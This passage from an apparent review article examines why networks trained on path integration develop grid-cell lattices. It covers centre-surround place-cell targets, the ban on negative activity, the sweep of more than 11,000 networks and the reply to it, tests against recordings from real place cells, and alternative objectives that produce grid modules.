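
$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{-|x-c_i|^2/2s_1^2}}{\sum_j e^{-|x-c_j|^2/2s_1^2}} - \frac{e^{-|x-c_i|^2/2s_2^2}}{\sum_j e^{-|x-c_j|^2/2s_2^2}}$$

Each sum runs over all the place cells. When many centres cover the floor evenly, each sum is roughly proportional to the volume of its Gaussian, so away from the walls a DoS is close to a DoG whose two Gaussians have equal volumes.

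Doubling both widths in the example would double the spacing, because the formula contains no other length. In simulations, Dordek and colleagues found a spacing of about 7.5 times the place-cell width, the same ratio as 91 cm to 12 cm. The formula fits the main network in the 2023 paper less well. Sorscher and colleagues list widths of 20 and 40 cm for that network, which would give a spacing of 151 cm, but the ideal grid maps they drew to match its scale have a spacing nearer 100 cm. They do warn that the softmax version can move the ring.

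### Squares from a square box

A plain Gaussian target should produce a flat map, yet networks trained on it sometimes develop square lattices. This happens because the box limits which frequencies are available and the network has more than one unit. If waves must fit into the box a whole number of times, the available frequencies in a 2.2-metre box are 2.86 radians per metre apart in each direction. Once one unit has the flat map, the next best waves for a plain Gaussian are the longest ones that fit. Those run parallel to the walls, and adding one in each direction produces a square lattice.

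For the equal-volume target in the example, the ring has a radius of 2.8 of these steps and passes close to many available waves. Three of these waves have directions 117, 117 and 127 degrees apart, and each has at least about 95% of the maximum power. A nearly triangular lattice can therefore fit in the box, but so can many other patterns, and nothing so far favours the triangular one.

### Why a ban on negative activity favours triangles

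A plane wave is negative half the time. A unit that cannot have negative activity can't reproduce such a wave exactly, and some mixtures of waves suffer less from this than others. Take three waves of equal strength whose directions are 120 degrees apart, with their crests meeting at one point:

$$g(x) = \cos(k_1\cdot x) + \cos(k_2\cdot x) + \cos(k_3\cdot x), \qquad k_1 + k_2 + k_3 = 0$$

Reversing a wave's direction leaves its stripes unchanged, so the three sets of stripes lie at 60 degrees to one another. The sum of the three waves rises to 3 at the points of a triangular lattice but falls only to −1.5 between them. A square lattice made from two waves ranges from −2 to 2. Measured in each map's own standard deviations, the deepest troughs are 1.2 below zero for the triangular lattice, 1.4 for a single set of stripes and 2.0 for the square lattice. A ban on negative values therefore affects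 the triangular map least.

Sorscher and colleagues generalized the argument by replacing the strict ban on negative activity with a cost, which they expanded in powers of *g*. The constant, linear and squared terms do not favour one mixture of waves over another, but the cubic term does, because it depends on the average of $g^3$ over the floor. The product of three waves averages to zero unless their frequency vectors sum to zero, and three vectors of equal length do that only if they form an equilateral triangle. The average of $g^3$ is 1.5 for the three-wave map above and zero for the stripes and the square lattice, so the cubic term, however small, breaks the tie in favour of the triangular lattice.

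Any activation function that treats positive and negative inputs asymmetrically has much the same effect as a ban on negative activity. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a slightly shifted tanh, which still allows negative activity, would qualify. A triangular lattice in a network is therefore weak evidence for the specific biological fact that neurons cannot fire at negative rates.

The proof covers a weak penalty, whereas networks usually impose a strict limit. Dordek and colleagues studied a strict limit on the connections in their own model, comparing lattices by how much of the strongest wave each could contain. They proved that stripes and square lattices cannot exceed 0.25 on this measure, and found a triangular solution that reaches 0.2558, only about 2% higher. *Hippocampal Spike-Timing Correlations Lead to Hexagonal Grid Fields* (2017) derives grid patterns from a learning rule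 based on the relative timing of spikes. The linear part of its theory predicts the spacing well, but the strict limit again makes it hard to determine mathematically when triangles will beat stripes.

### The same three patterns in three architectures

To test the theory, Sorscher and colleagues trained three kinds of network. The first was Dordek's single layer, which receives place-cell activity and does no path integration. The second was Banino's LSTM followed by a linear layer. The third was a plain recurrent network in which the hidden units that might become grid-like are connected to one another and do the path integration.

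All three networks produced square lattices when the targets were broad plain bumps, irregular patterns when the targets were centre-surround, and triangular lattices when centre-surround targets were combined with a ban on negative values. (In the single layer, the ban applied to both its maps and its output weights.) Changing the target or the constraint changed the type of pattern. The task made no visible difference, even though two of the networks had to path-integrate and one did not.

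"Broad" may not quite describe the first case, because the settings that Sorscher and colleagues list for square lattices in Banino's architecture include bumps only 5 cm wide, in a 2.2-metre arena. According to the theory, a plain Gaussian favours the longest waves at any width, but less strongly as the bump narrows. At 1 cm, the width of Banino's original target, the power is almost the same for every wave that matters. Sorscher and colleagues obtained irregular patterns with that target too, which fits the ragged maps in the *Nature* paper.

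In the 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues trained a plain recurrent network with 4,096 hidden units on a DoS target with 512 simulated place cells. They separately varied the activation function and the weight decay, a penalty on large connections between the hidden units. The activation function was either tanh or a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero.

ReLU networks had much higher average grid scores than tanh networks at every strength of weight decay. Both kinds still reached a low error inside the training arena, so a network could be accurate there without the triangular lattice. Increasing weight decay mainly helped the networks keep track of position outside the arena, until the penalty became so strong that training failed. The lattice and the ability to path-integrate in new territory therefore came from different choices.

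Other learning rules can produce the same patterns. Tang, Barron and Bogacz (2024), in *Learning grid cells by predictive coding*, trained networks with predictive coding, which is more biologically plausible than the usual training procedure. Triangular lattices developed both in a static version of the problem and in one with movement. We would expect this if the lattice is the best solution to the encoding problem, because the best solution doesn't depend on how a network finds it.

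### A torus inside the trained network

The theory concerns the maps of single units and does not explain how a network holds and updates a position. To find out, Sorscher and colleagues searched their trained ReLU network for stable states, patterns of activity that barely change when the velocity is zero. They started the search from a 100 by 100 grid of locations in the arena.

The stable states lay roughly on a torus, as in the hand-built attractor model and in Gardner's recordings. When the researchers projected the states onto suitable pairs of axes, one pair for each of the lattice's three directions, each projection formed a ring. A separate method, which counts the loops and cavities in a cloud of data points, found one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity, as expected for a torus. Maps of smoothed noise did not form rings under the same projection method,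 so the method alone doesn't create them.

The torus describes only part of the network's activity. The six axes that revealed the rings accounted for 52% of the variance. In the full space of 4,096 units, the activity returned only approximately to its starting point after the animal moved one lattice spacing. It returned much closer to that point when the analysis included only units with high grid scores. Many of the other units had stable but irregular maps.

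Sorscher and colleagues arranged the units on an imaginary sheet by the positions of their lattices and found that the wiring resembled the attractor model only on average. The outgoing connections of individual units had no obvious pattern, but the average across units had a centre-surround profile. Unlike the attractor model, the trained network had no separate groups of units with connections shifted north, south, east or west, but the units' combined effect still pushed the pattern in the right direction when the animal moved. Someone studying the network one connection at a time would probably have missed the mechanism.

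### What the theory assumes

The derivation assumes that the hidden layer's activity is already a fixed function of location. A recurrent network that receives velocities has to learn such a function, because at first its activity at a location can depend on the path taken there. Schaeffer and colleagues make this their first objection and conclude that the theory is really about the frequencies in the target. Sorscher and colleagues had acknowledged part of this gap in 2019, when they wrote that the theory doesn't explain how networks learn to stabilise and update their patterns.

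The version with many units also assumes that their maps are orthonormal, meaning that all have the same overall strength and the product of any two, summed over locations, is zero. This assumption is harmless if activity can be negative, because the output weights can undo any reversible mixing of the maps. If activity can't be negative, most mixtures are ruled out because they would contain negative values. Two nonnegative maps can be orthogonal only if they never overlap, but the cells of a real grid module overlap heavily. Schaeffer and colleagues found no reason why ordinary training should lead to orthonormal maps, and the trained networks contain many units with nearly the same lattice.

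The eigenvectors are waves only if identical place cells cover the environment evenly. Sorscher and colleagues called this assumption a simplification, and Schaeffer and colleagues consider it biologically unlikely. Dorrell and Whittington point out that no one has observed place cells with the required ring of suppression. Plain Gaussians fit real place cells better. The defence in the 2023 paper is that the theory doesn't need realistic place cells, because any set of stable spatial responses with the same similarity matrix *C* would do. That is mathematically correct, but it doesn't establish which population in the brain, if any, has such a matrix.

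The theory explains modules less well. Dordek and colleagues found two groups of spacings with a ratio of about 1.4, close to the ratio in rats. However, the longest waves that fit in a square box have frequencies in the ratio 1, √2, 2, √5 and 2√2, so the box alone produces ratios of about 1.4. Sorscher and colleagues saw the same ratios in their simulations and warned that they could give the illusion of a biological hierarchy.

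Within these limits, the theory explains which pattern to expect from a given target. The type of lattice and its approximate spacing follow from the shape of the simulated place cells, which the experimenter chooses before training. The derivation does not use velocity. This weakens the claim that path integration produced the lattices, even if training runs follow the theory only some of the time. Sorscher and colleagues themselves cite Dordek's model as proof that the existence of grid cells does not imply path integration.

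Path integration may still affect how the lattices are oriented relative to one another. Dorrell and Whittington report that in the versions without it, the lattices fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees, an arrangement nobody has seen in animals. When a recurrent network has to path-integrate and match the same kind of target, its lattices share one orientation, as they do in a real grid-cell module.

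## The sweep of 11,000 networks and the dispute over it

If the target code determines which pattern appears, lattices should appear and disappear as experimenters change the target while keeping the task the same. For *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks to estimate how likely a network trained to path-integrate is to develop grid-like units. They concluded that such units almost never develop unless the experimenter picks a special target. Sorscher's group disputed this in November 2022, and the critics published two further papers in 2023.

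### What the sweep varied, and what counted as success

Schaeffer and colleagues trained every network in the usual 2.2-metre arena with velocity inputs, but varied nearly everything else. They used plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and two other gated designs, with four activation functions and three optimisers (the algorithms that use errors to adjust the weights). They also varied dropout, the penalty on large weights, the starting weights and the random seed.

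The sweep covered five target codes: ordinary coordinates, polar coordinates, plain Gaussian bumps, DoG and DoS. For the bump-like codes, it also varied the widths of the bumps and the surround, the relative heights of the two Gaussians in a DoG, and the number of fields per simulated place cell. Trying every combination would have taken too much computing, so the researchers focused on settings close to those that had produced grids in earlier papers. They argue that this biased the search in favour of finding grids.

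A network counted as a path integrator if its position error was under 10 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues call this optimal, but a network that receives exact velocities could in principle make no error. They also measured the error inside the training arena, where a network can do well without having learned to add up movements in new territory, as Banino's network had shown. The sweep therefore shows that networks can track position accurately within a familiar box without grids, which is a slightly narrower result than the paper's wording suggests.

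The rule for grids was very lenient, since a network "possibly" had grid cells if even one hidden unit scored above 0.8. This makes a negative result more convincing, because a network with no unit above 0.8 is unlikely to contain a grid module. But one high score among a thousand units may be luck, so for the positive cases the researchers also compared the full distribution of scores with that of smoothed, thresholded noise.

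### Results by target code

Most networks learned to track position whatever the target. Whether they developed lattices depended on the target, as the table shows.

| Target code | Lattices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coordinates | None |
| Polar coordinates | None |
| Plain Gaussian bumps | None |
| DoG, equal heights | None |
| DoG, heights in the range the theory favours | Rare |
| DoS, one well-chosen width | Yes, usually with a single spacing per network |
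| DoS, mixed widths and several fields per cell | None |

Some units in the Gaussian networks did score highly, but their maps had triangular symmetry without a repeating pattern.

The contrast between Gaussian and DoS targets is the most informative in the table. Both are banks of bumps, and networks trained on either minimised cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions. Switching from coordinates to bumps also changes the error measure, so that comparison isolates the effect of the target code less cleanly.

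Cueva and Wei got rectangular lattices from networks that reported ordinary coordinates, but only with noise inside the network and a penalty on activity. Neither appears in the list of settings that the sweep varied. So the sweep doesn't contradict their result or support the broader claim by Schaeffer and colleagues that lattices of any shape appear only with DoS targets.

### One run in 1,086

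The finer tests concern the relative heights of the two Gaussians in a DoG. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the 2019 paper by Sorscher's group and two related ones described a DoG with equal heights, but the code used a DoS. The difference matters because the theory predicts no lattice for equal heights. When they trained networks on equal-height targets over a range of widths, with otherwise ideal settings for grids, no lattices formed.

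This was first of all a reporting error, and Sorscher's group corrected it. In the version of their theory published in *Neuron* in October 2022, they give the softmax formula explicitly and note that its normalisation differs slightly from that of a DoG. But anyone who had followed the earlier descriptions exactly would have got no grids and might well have blamed their own code.

Next, the critics fixed the widths of both Gaussians at values that work well and varied the heights. No lattices appeared outside the range in which the theory allows them. Inside that range, most networks still had grid scores no better than those of smoothed noise and well below those of DoS networks. The critics then searched the favourable range more densely, using heights that closely matched those a DoS creates. Out of 1,086 runs, one scored higher than the DoS networks, with a narrow Gaussian about 3.57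 times as tall as the wide one. Two more runs with the same settings but different seeds scored poorly.

The one-in-1,086 result was measured against the score distribution of DoS networks at their best width. A network could fall short of that benchmark and still contain some real lattices, so the result is not the chance of getting grids from a DoG. The comparison with noise is more damaging to the theory, because most of these networks failed it too.

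The result is also rather odd, because away from the walls a DoS is nearly the same as a DoG whose Gaussians have equal volume (a height ratio of 4 when the surround is twice as wide as the centre). If the target's frequencies determine the maps, targets that similar should produce similar maps. The two codes differ near the walls, where fewer place cells share the softmax's total, but nobody in the exchange showed that this explains the difference in results. The target's frequencies are also the same in all three seeds, so the differences between those runs point to something the theory leaves out.

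### Spacing and modules

With DoS targets, where grids do form, the experimenter's choice of width sets their spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues trained three networks at each of a series of widths and found that the spacing of the grid-like units rose steadily with width. Almost every network had a single cluster of spacings, or module, whereas animals have several. Sorscher's group had already said in 2019 that multiple modules do not emerge from their framework, so the two sides agree on this.

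A match between a network's grid spacing and an animal's is therefore not a successful prediction, because a different width would have given a different spacing. The critics also pooled networks trained at different widths, treated each network's spacing as a separate module, and found ratios between neighbouring spacings closer to 1 than to the 1.4 found in animals. This result adds little, because those ratios depend on how finely the experimenter steps through the widths.

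### Less uniform place cells

In the 2022 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues also tested less uniform simulated place cells. Real place cells differ in field size, and many have more than one field. The researchers started from the settings that had worked best for grids, a 12 cm centre and a surround twice as wide, and changed only the place cells. Each cell now had four fields on average, with widths from 6 cm to 1 metre and a surround 1.25 to 4.5 times as wide as the centre. Position error stayed as low as before, but the grids disappeared.

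The theory also predicts this, at least for such a wide mixture. When the surround is twice as wide as the centre, the favoured wavelength is about 6.5 times the centre's width, so it is longer than the room for any bump wider than about 34 cm. Around 70% of the range from 6 cm to 1 metre is above that width. A narrower spread of widths would have been a fairer imitation of the hippocampus and might have preserved some lattices.

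The experiment also made two changes at once, adding randomly scattered fields and varying the field widths, and the varied widths probably mattered more. Under the theory, the extra fields should do little to disrupt the lattices, because a DoS has no net volume and the similarities between unrelated fields cancel out on average. Still, the networks tracked position equally well with and without lattices, and only the target had changed.

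### The reply and the retests

In November 2022, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the new results were consistent with their theory. They wrote that hexagonal grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and fail to emerge when it predicts they should not. The critics responded in December 2023 with *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. This report's account of the reply's detailed arguments relies on the critics' response, which quotes and paraphrases them.

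The two sides also disagreed about what the 2022 paper had criticized. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the reply as calling their paper an accusation of "non-transparent fine-tuning". They answer that they objected to the use of a target designed to produce grids in papers whose main claim was that grids come from path integration, and never to tuning itself, which every deep network needs.

In the *Neuron* paper, Sorscher and colleagues disclosed that their result depends on a centre-surround target, but not in the highlights. The first highlight is "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells". According to the short summary on the same page, they found that "nonnegative firing rates and center-surround outputs are essential", and their discussion lists the centre-surround structure as one of two "simple biological constraints". The critics complain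 that the highlights left out this condition even after the sweep had appeared, but the journal had received the revised manuscript in May 2022, three months before the sweep was first posted.

#### Target width and network size

In the 2022 sweep, changing the DoS width within a range of 8 to 20 cm could make the grids disappear. According to the critics, the reply described the grids as robust to width but showed only widths from 11 to 13 cm. The only difference the critics could find in the published settings was the number of hidden units, which was 1,024 in the sweep and 4,096 in the reply. They repeated their test with 4,096 units and found the same sensitivity to width.

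Both observations can be correct, because a pattern can persist when the width changes by one centimetre but disappear when it changes by eight. The wider range is reasonable to test because it includes 20 cm, the width the *Neuron* paper lists for its main network.

The theory should predict some of this sensitivity in a small room. A 20 cm bump with a 40 cm surround favours waves about 131 cm long, and few waves near that length fit into a 2.2-metre box a whole number of times. Among sets of three waves whose frequency vectors sum to zero, the strongest has directions 135, 135 and 90 degrees apart, which places the peaks on a square lattice. The room's size can't be the whole explanation, because the *Neuron* network did develop triangular lattices at its listed width. At 8 cm many more waves are available, so the room's size would not explain a failure at that width.

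#### Gaussian targets, dropout and learning rate

The argument over Gaussian targets matters more, since plain bumps resemble real place cells better than a DoS does. The critics report that the reply disputed their negative result and came with new code in which Gaussian targets produced square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues examined this code. It used an LSTM followed by a dense layer, much like Banino's network, instead of the simpler recurrent network in the group's main experiments. The lattices appeared in the dense layer, which had 50% dropout, but not in the recurrent units, which add up the movements.

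When the critics reduced or removed the dropout, the square lattices disappeared and the position error stayed about the same. In 2022 they had also reported, without showing the data, that Banino's own architecture produces no lattices without dropout, which agrees with what Banino and colleagues found. Dropout is therefore probably one of the causes of the lattices in this type of network, and it has nothing to do with path integration.

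Lowering the learning rate also removed the lattices, as did replacing the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent. According to the main text, neither change affected path integration, but according to a figure caption in the appendix, a higher learning rate improved it. The caption may be a mistake. If the caption is right, the networks with the lower rate may have learned less, which would make their missing lattices weaker evidence. The dropout result doesn't have this problem.

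The critics then went back to the simpler recurrent network and trained it on Gaussian targets with widths from 5 to 50 cm, in steps of 2.5 cm. They looked for triangular lattices with ReLU units and square lattices with tanh units. In both cases, the scores were lower than those of smoothed noise at almost every level of smoothing tested. The critics also cite Xu and colleagues, who found no lattices with Gaussian targets until they added another term to the training objective.

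This directly conflicts with the *Neuron* paper, in which Sorscher and colleagues show square lattices from broad Gaussian targets in all three of their architectures, including the simple recurrent network. The settings they list for square lattices are for the LSTM, trained with Adam at a fairly high learning rate of 0.01. The list omits a dropout rate, although they describe the architecture as a replication of Banino's. On the published evidence, Gaussian targets can produce square lattices in an LSTM with heavy dropout. It is unsettled whether they do so in a plain recurrent network, but the critics' test was more thorough, with a sweep of 19 widths and a noise control.

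#### Square lattices where triangles should win

The theory's best-known prediction is that preventing negative activity favours triangular lattices over square ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by replacing tanh with ReLU in networks with DoS targets and otherwise standard settings, using three seeds for each activation function. The 60-degree scores rose, as predicted, but the 90-degree scores in the same networks rose more, and inspecting the highest-scoring units confirmed that some maps were square. Training lasted 20 times as long as in the *Neuron* paper, so the square maps weren't triangular lattices still forming.

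The length of training may support the opposite conclusion, though. Sorscher and colleagues had noticed that irregular units develop late, after many triangular ones have appeared. A run 20 times as long could therefore produce a different mix of maps from the one they described. The critics don't report how the square units developed over time.

Square lattices are also more feasible in a small box than in the idealised proof, which assumes that all the waves have the same length. In a 2.2-metre box with a 12 cm target, waves of somewhat different lengths have nearly the same power. In one set of three waves that forms a square lattice, each wave has at least 85% of the maximum power, compared with about 95% for the best nearly triangular set. It isn't surprising that a network with thousands of units uses both. The theory can therefore still describe tendencies, but this doesn't support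 the claim that it predicts "precisely" when hexagonal grids emerge.

### How much the total is worth

The share of the 11,000 networks that developed grids means very little, because it depends on how many of the runs used DoS. Suppose that half of all DoS networks develop grids and no others do. The success rate would then be 5% in a sweep where a tenth of the runs use DoS, and 50% in a sweep where all of them do. There is no natural population of "networks trained to path-integrate" to sample fairly, so the "approximate probability" that Schaeffer and colleagues set out to estimate is not well defined.

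The contrasts between targets don't depend on such weights. Gaussian and DoS networks had the same task and comparable accuracy, but only the DoS networks formed lattices. Replacing uniform place cells with varied ones removed the lattices without changing accuracy. Because these are controlled comparisons, a few dozen well-chosen runs would have been nearly as convincing as several thousand. They are direct evidence that, in this setup, path integration is not sufficient for grids and that whether grids form depends on the choice of target.

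The reply's summary of the theory is only partly right. The sweep mostly found no lattices where the theory predicts none, as with equal-height DoG targets and heights outside the favourable range, but networks also often failed to form lattices where the theory predicts them. Schaeffer and colleagues call the theory's condition necessary but insufficient, which is fair for plain recurrent networks trained on bump-like targets. Cueva and Wei's coordinate networks show that the condition isn't necessary for lattices in general.

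Sensitivity to parameters would not refute the theory as an account of the brain. In their 2026 review of the dispute, Dorrell and Whittington call the tuning problem "clearly not fatal", because a brain could use the parameters that work. Eyes likewise need a lens whose curvature falls within narrow limits, and they develop one. Sensitivity does count against a different argument, that grids emerge so readily from the task that the task must explain them, because that argument requires grids to emerge across a wide range of parameters.

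### Do real place cells fit the theory?

Dorrell and Whittington consider the shape of the target a greater threat. If the brain used the necessary place cells, the narrow range of parameters would be a discovery about the brain, so it matters whether the brain uses them. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) checked two of the theory's requirements against recordings from animals.

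One requirement is that the similarity of the place-cell population's code at two locations depends only on the displacement between them, because otherwise the best maps are not waves. This was already doubtful because place cells cluster around walls, landmarks and rewards. The critics tested it by computing a similarity matrix for each of 320 recording sessions of calcium imaging, which tracks activity through fluorescence. If the requirement holds, the values along each diagonal of the matrix are equal, so they measured how far each matrix was from the closest one with that property.

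For comparison, they created 15,000 ideal DoG place cells of one width. For each session, they drew a random sample of these with the same number of cells and locations as the recording, and measured the same distance. The real and artificial distances differed significantly, with p-values of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the raw distance and 10⁻⁸⁷ for the distance relative to the size of the matrix.

Those p-values overstate the case. The artificial cells were identical except for their positions, and no real recording could match that, if only because of noise. With 320 sessions, even a harmless difference would be statistically significant. The test doesn't measure how much deviation the theory can tolerate before the lattices break down, which is what matters. The leading eigenvectors of the real matrices are more useful evidence. They should be waves but were not periodic, as the paper shows for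 four sessions picked at random.

The other requirement is a ring of suppression around each place field. Recordings of place-cell spikes don't show one, but a place cell is nearly silent outside its field and can't fire much less, so suppression might be visible only in the voltage inside the cell. Schaeffer and colleagues collected published voltage recordings from three studies of the hippocampus and found no ring near the place fields. They inspected only a small number of traces and used no statistics, but a ring as strong as those in the simulations should be visible in them.

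The surround might still exist in the brain, but only in the summed input that grid cells send to place cells, with other inputs masking it. Sorscher and colleagues describe the surround this way in their recurrent models, where grid-like units excite the place cells nearest the animal's position and inhibit their neighbours. The critics know of no dataset or experimental technique that could test this idea. Dorrell and Whittington allow that the theory could be making an interesting prediction about how place cells and grid cells are linked, but they see no current evidence for this link. The target that produces grids in these networks therefore has no known counterpart in the brain.

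### Many objectives, many solutions

The dispute rests on a more general problem with inferring a network's purpose from its units. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that different training objectives can have the same solution. Dordek's model, which only compresses place-cell activity, develops triangular lattices, and so does a recurrent network trained to path-integrate with DoS targets. Someone who saw only the units' maps could not tell which objective had produced them.

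The relation also fails in the other direction, because many sets of weights may reach the same low error on one objective. Which set a network ends up with depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and the constraints on its units. The brain has its own constraints, such as the energy needed for firing and the ways other areas use the signal. Even a researcher who guessed the brain's objective correctly could therefore train a network on it and get the wrong cells. The three DoG runs that differed only in their seed are a small example, since one formed good lattices and two did not.

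Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some predictions from trained networks deserve more trust than others. A network that learns to find ripe apples in colour photographs will have to represent round red things somehow, and so will an animal that does the same. But the task leaves almost entirely open how that representation is spread over individual units. The group would expect trained networks and brains to agree on the tuning of single units only where the demands of the task outweigh every other influence, which evidently isn't the case for path integration in a small box.

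Dorrell and Whittington are more optimistic about what single cells can reveal. They think a few facts about grid-cell tuning have been enough to rule out many theories, including those that leave out path integration. The two positions are compatible, because a mismatch is stronger evidence against a theory than a match is for it. An objective that reliably produces lattices with the wrong alignment, or only one module where animals have several, can't be the full explanation, but an objective that produces the right lattices is still only one of possibly many candidates. Dorrell and Whittington also warn that a finding in a trained network may come from any of the choices made in building it, and that testing all of them is often hard.

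## Other training objectives that produce grid cells

The sweep linked triangular lattices to a single kind of target code, but every network had to report positions in a form the experimenters chose. Other groups have instead specified what a good code for position should do and optimised networks or codes to do it. Several of these objectives produce triangular lattices without centre-surround place cells, and two produce several modules at once. All of them include terms besides path integration, so it matters why their designers added those terms.

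### Preserving distances

Conformal isometry is the requirement that a short step in the room should change the population's activity by an amount proportional to the step's length, whatever its direction. If *g(x)* is the list of all the units' activities at location *x*, the condition is

$$\lVert g(x+\Delta x) - g(x)\rVert = s\,\lVert \Delta x\rVert + o(\lVert \Delta x\rVert)$$

where *s* is a constant and the last term is negligible for short steps. Distances between nearby places can then be read directly from the activity.

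In *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, Dehong Xu's group built this condition into the network's wiring. The network computes how fast its activity would change with movement in the current direction and divides the movement signal by that rate. If the activity would change twice as fast for a step north as for a step east, the rule halves the northward signal relative to the eastward one. Both linear and nonlinear versions developed triangular lattices. The network still had to reproduce simulated place cells, but these were plain Gaussians. The group also divided the units into blocks and gave each block its own *s*, so having several modules was a design choice rather than a result.

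Pettersen and colleagues dropped the place cells and the movement too. As Dorrell and Whittington describe it, their model looks for the code with nonnegative activities and a fixed length, $\lVert g(x)\rVert = 1$, that minimises

$$L = \alpha\, E\Big[e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\big(\lVert x-x'\rVert - \lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert\big)^2\Big] - (1-\alpha)\,E\big[\lVert g(x)\rVert_1\big]$$

Here *E* is an average over locations. The first term penalises mismatch between distance in the room and distance in the code, mainly for pairs of locations within about σ of each other. The second term, with the minus sign as printed, rewards a large sum of activities, although Dorrell and Whittington call it a penalty. For an activity vector of fixed length, a larger sum means activity is spread over more units.

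This objective produces triangular lattices, and σ controls their spacing. Dorrell and Whittington show that the objective selects a band of frequencies, much as a centre-surround target does. A wave much longer than σ hardly changes between neighbouring places, so it can't separate them, while very short waves make neighbouring places too different. If σ is much larger than the room, the best code consists of place cells. The experimenter therefore sets the grid spacing by choosing σ, as they did before by choosing the place-cell width, and a match with an animal's grid spacing would again prove little. The lattices also split into two groups rotated by about 30 degrees, the misalignment seen in other models without path integration.

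Preserving distances over short steps doesn't favour triangular lattices over square ones. Take a module whose maps are sums of equally strong waves of one frequency *k*, raised by a constant so that they are never negative, with shifted copies spread evenly over the floor. The squared distance between the codes for two locations is then proportional to

$$\sum_i \big[1-\cos(k_i\cdot\Delta x)\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (k_i\cdot\Delta x)^2$$

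for short steps. With three waves at 60 degrees to one another, the right-hand side is ¾*k*²‖Δ*x*‖² in every direction. With two perpendicular waves it is ½*k*²‖Δ*x*‖², also in every direction, so the square lattice passes the test as well. The difference appears over longer steps. For a step of half a wavelength, the distance in the code varies with direction by about 27% for the square lattice and only 2% for the triangular one.

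A simulation by a different Xu points to the same gap. In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) forced the activity of 32 units to lie on a torus and trained them with a distance-preserving loss and a second term that held the torus at a chosen size. Triangular lattices developed only at intermediate sizes, while smaller tori gave diffuse maps and larger ones gave square-like lattices. Xu and colleagues conclude that a torus and local distance preservation are not sufficient to produce a triangular lattice, and they leave open what else is needed. They measure the torus's size from the average activity vector, so the term that fixes it is closely related to the second term in Pettersen's loss.

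### A code that movement can update

Dorrell, Latham and colleagues, in *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022), turned path integration into a condition on the code itself. For every displacement *d* there must be a single matrix *W(d)* such that

$$g(x+d) = W(d)\,g(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

The matrix depends on the movement, not the location, so a circuit that has learned the matrix for one step north can use it anywhere.

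This condition severely limits what the maps can look like. A step north followed by a step east leads to the same place as the two steps in the opposite order, so the matrices must give the same result in either order. Waves behave in the required way. Shifting cos(*k*·*x*) by *d* gives

$$\cos(k\cdot(x+d)) = \cos(k\cdot d)\cos(k\cdot x) - \sin(k\cdot d)\sin(k\cdot x)$$

and the two weights, cos(*k*·*d*) and −sin(*k*·*d*), do not depend on *x*. With bounded activity, every unit's map has to be a constant plus a sum of such waves, and all the units draw on the same short list of frequencies. The list is short because each wave takes up two dimensions of the population's activity, one for its sine and one for its cosine. With one more dimension for the constant, *N* units can carry at most (*N* − 1)/2 waves.

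Path integration aligns the lattices because the units can't carry enough waves for each lattice to have its own orientation. A triangular lattice uses three waves, so 100 differently oriented lattices would need 300, but 100 units can carry only 49. Even a single misaligned unit would violate the equation, which requires each unit's activity after a step to be a weighted sum of the units' activities before it. No weighted sum of the misaligned unit's own map and the other units' differently oriented lattices gives its lattice shifted by an arbitrary step. That requires other units with the same lattice in different positions, which a grid module provides.

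This argument allows two orientations if each has enough units, but each group would then be a separate module. Without the path-integration condition, units don't need partners, so their lattices need not align. Dorrell and Whittington report that adding path integration to Pettersen's distance-preserving objective produced a single aligned module.

Xu and colleagues also derive the torus from the fact that displacements can be combined in any order. These displacements form a commutative group, and the only compact, connected, commutative Lie groups are tori.

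Using a separate matrix for every velocity is not very realistic as a model of neurons, though Dorrell and Whittington suggest that movement signals could have the same effect by gating parts of a circuit. These models also cannot reproduce cells that both fire in a lattice pattern and prefer a particular heading, because they build velocity into the connections.

### Why several modules need a nonlinear loss

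The condition on *W(d)* doesn't determine how many modules there should be. That depends on how the objective measures the quality of the code. A linear coding loss depends in direct proportion on the similarity of the codes for two locations, $g(x)^T g(x')$. In a code made of evenly shifted waves, this similarity is

$$g(x)^T g(x') = \sum_j p_j \cos\big(k_j\cdot(x-x')\big)$$

where $p_j$ is the power given to wave *j*. The loss is then a weighted sum of the powers, and their total is fixed. Ignoring the ban on negative activity, the best choice is to put all the power into the frequency with the most favourable weight. A second module with another spacing would take power away from that frequency and make the loss worse.

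*Actionable Neural Representations* introduced a nonlinear alternative. Training minimises

$$\iint \chi(x,x')\; e^{-\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert^2/2\sigma_g^2}\; dp(x)\,dp(x')$$

where χ weights each pair of locations, *dp* reflects how often the animal visits them, and $\sigma_g$ sets how different two codes must be to count as distinct. Suppose that $\sigma_g$ is 0.4. One pair of locations has nearly the same code, at a distance of 0.2, and another is already well separated, at 1.2. If the squared distance grows by 0.1 in each pair, a linear loss gives the same credit for both changes. The exponential falls by 0.237 for the first pair and by 0.003 for the second, so separating the confused pair earns about 80 times as much.

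With a linear loss, extra separation elsewhere can therefore compensate for the ambiguity of a single module, but this doesn't work with the nonlinear loss, which favours adding a module with a different spacing.

Dorrell and Whittington explain the same distinction by how the code is read. Twenty on-off neurons can mark 20 positions if each neuron marks its own, or up to 2²⁰ (about a million) if each combination of active neurons marks one. But a linear readout can't respond only to a specific combination, so the extra combinations don't improve performance on an objective based on linear readout.

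They then optimised nonnegative codes of fixed length under each combination of assumptions. "Few" and "many" neurons are relative to the number of positions the code must distinguish.

| Neurons | Coding loss | Path integration required? | Best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Linear | No | Place cells |
| Few | Linear | Yes | One module of grid cells |
| Few | Nonlinear | No | Place cells with several scattered fields |
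| Few | Nonlinear | Yes | Several modules of grid cells |
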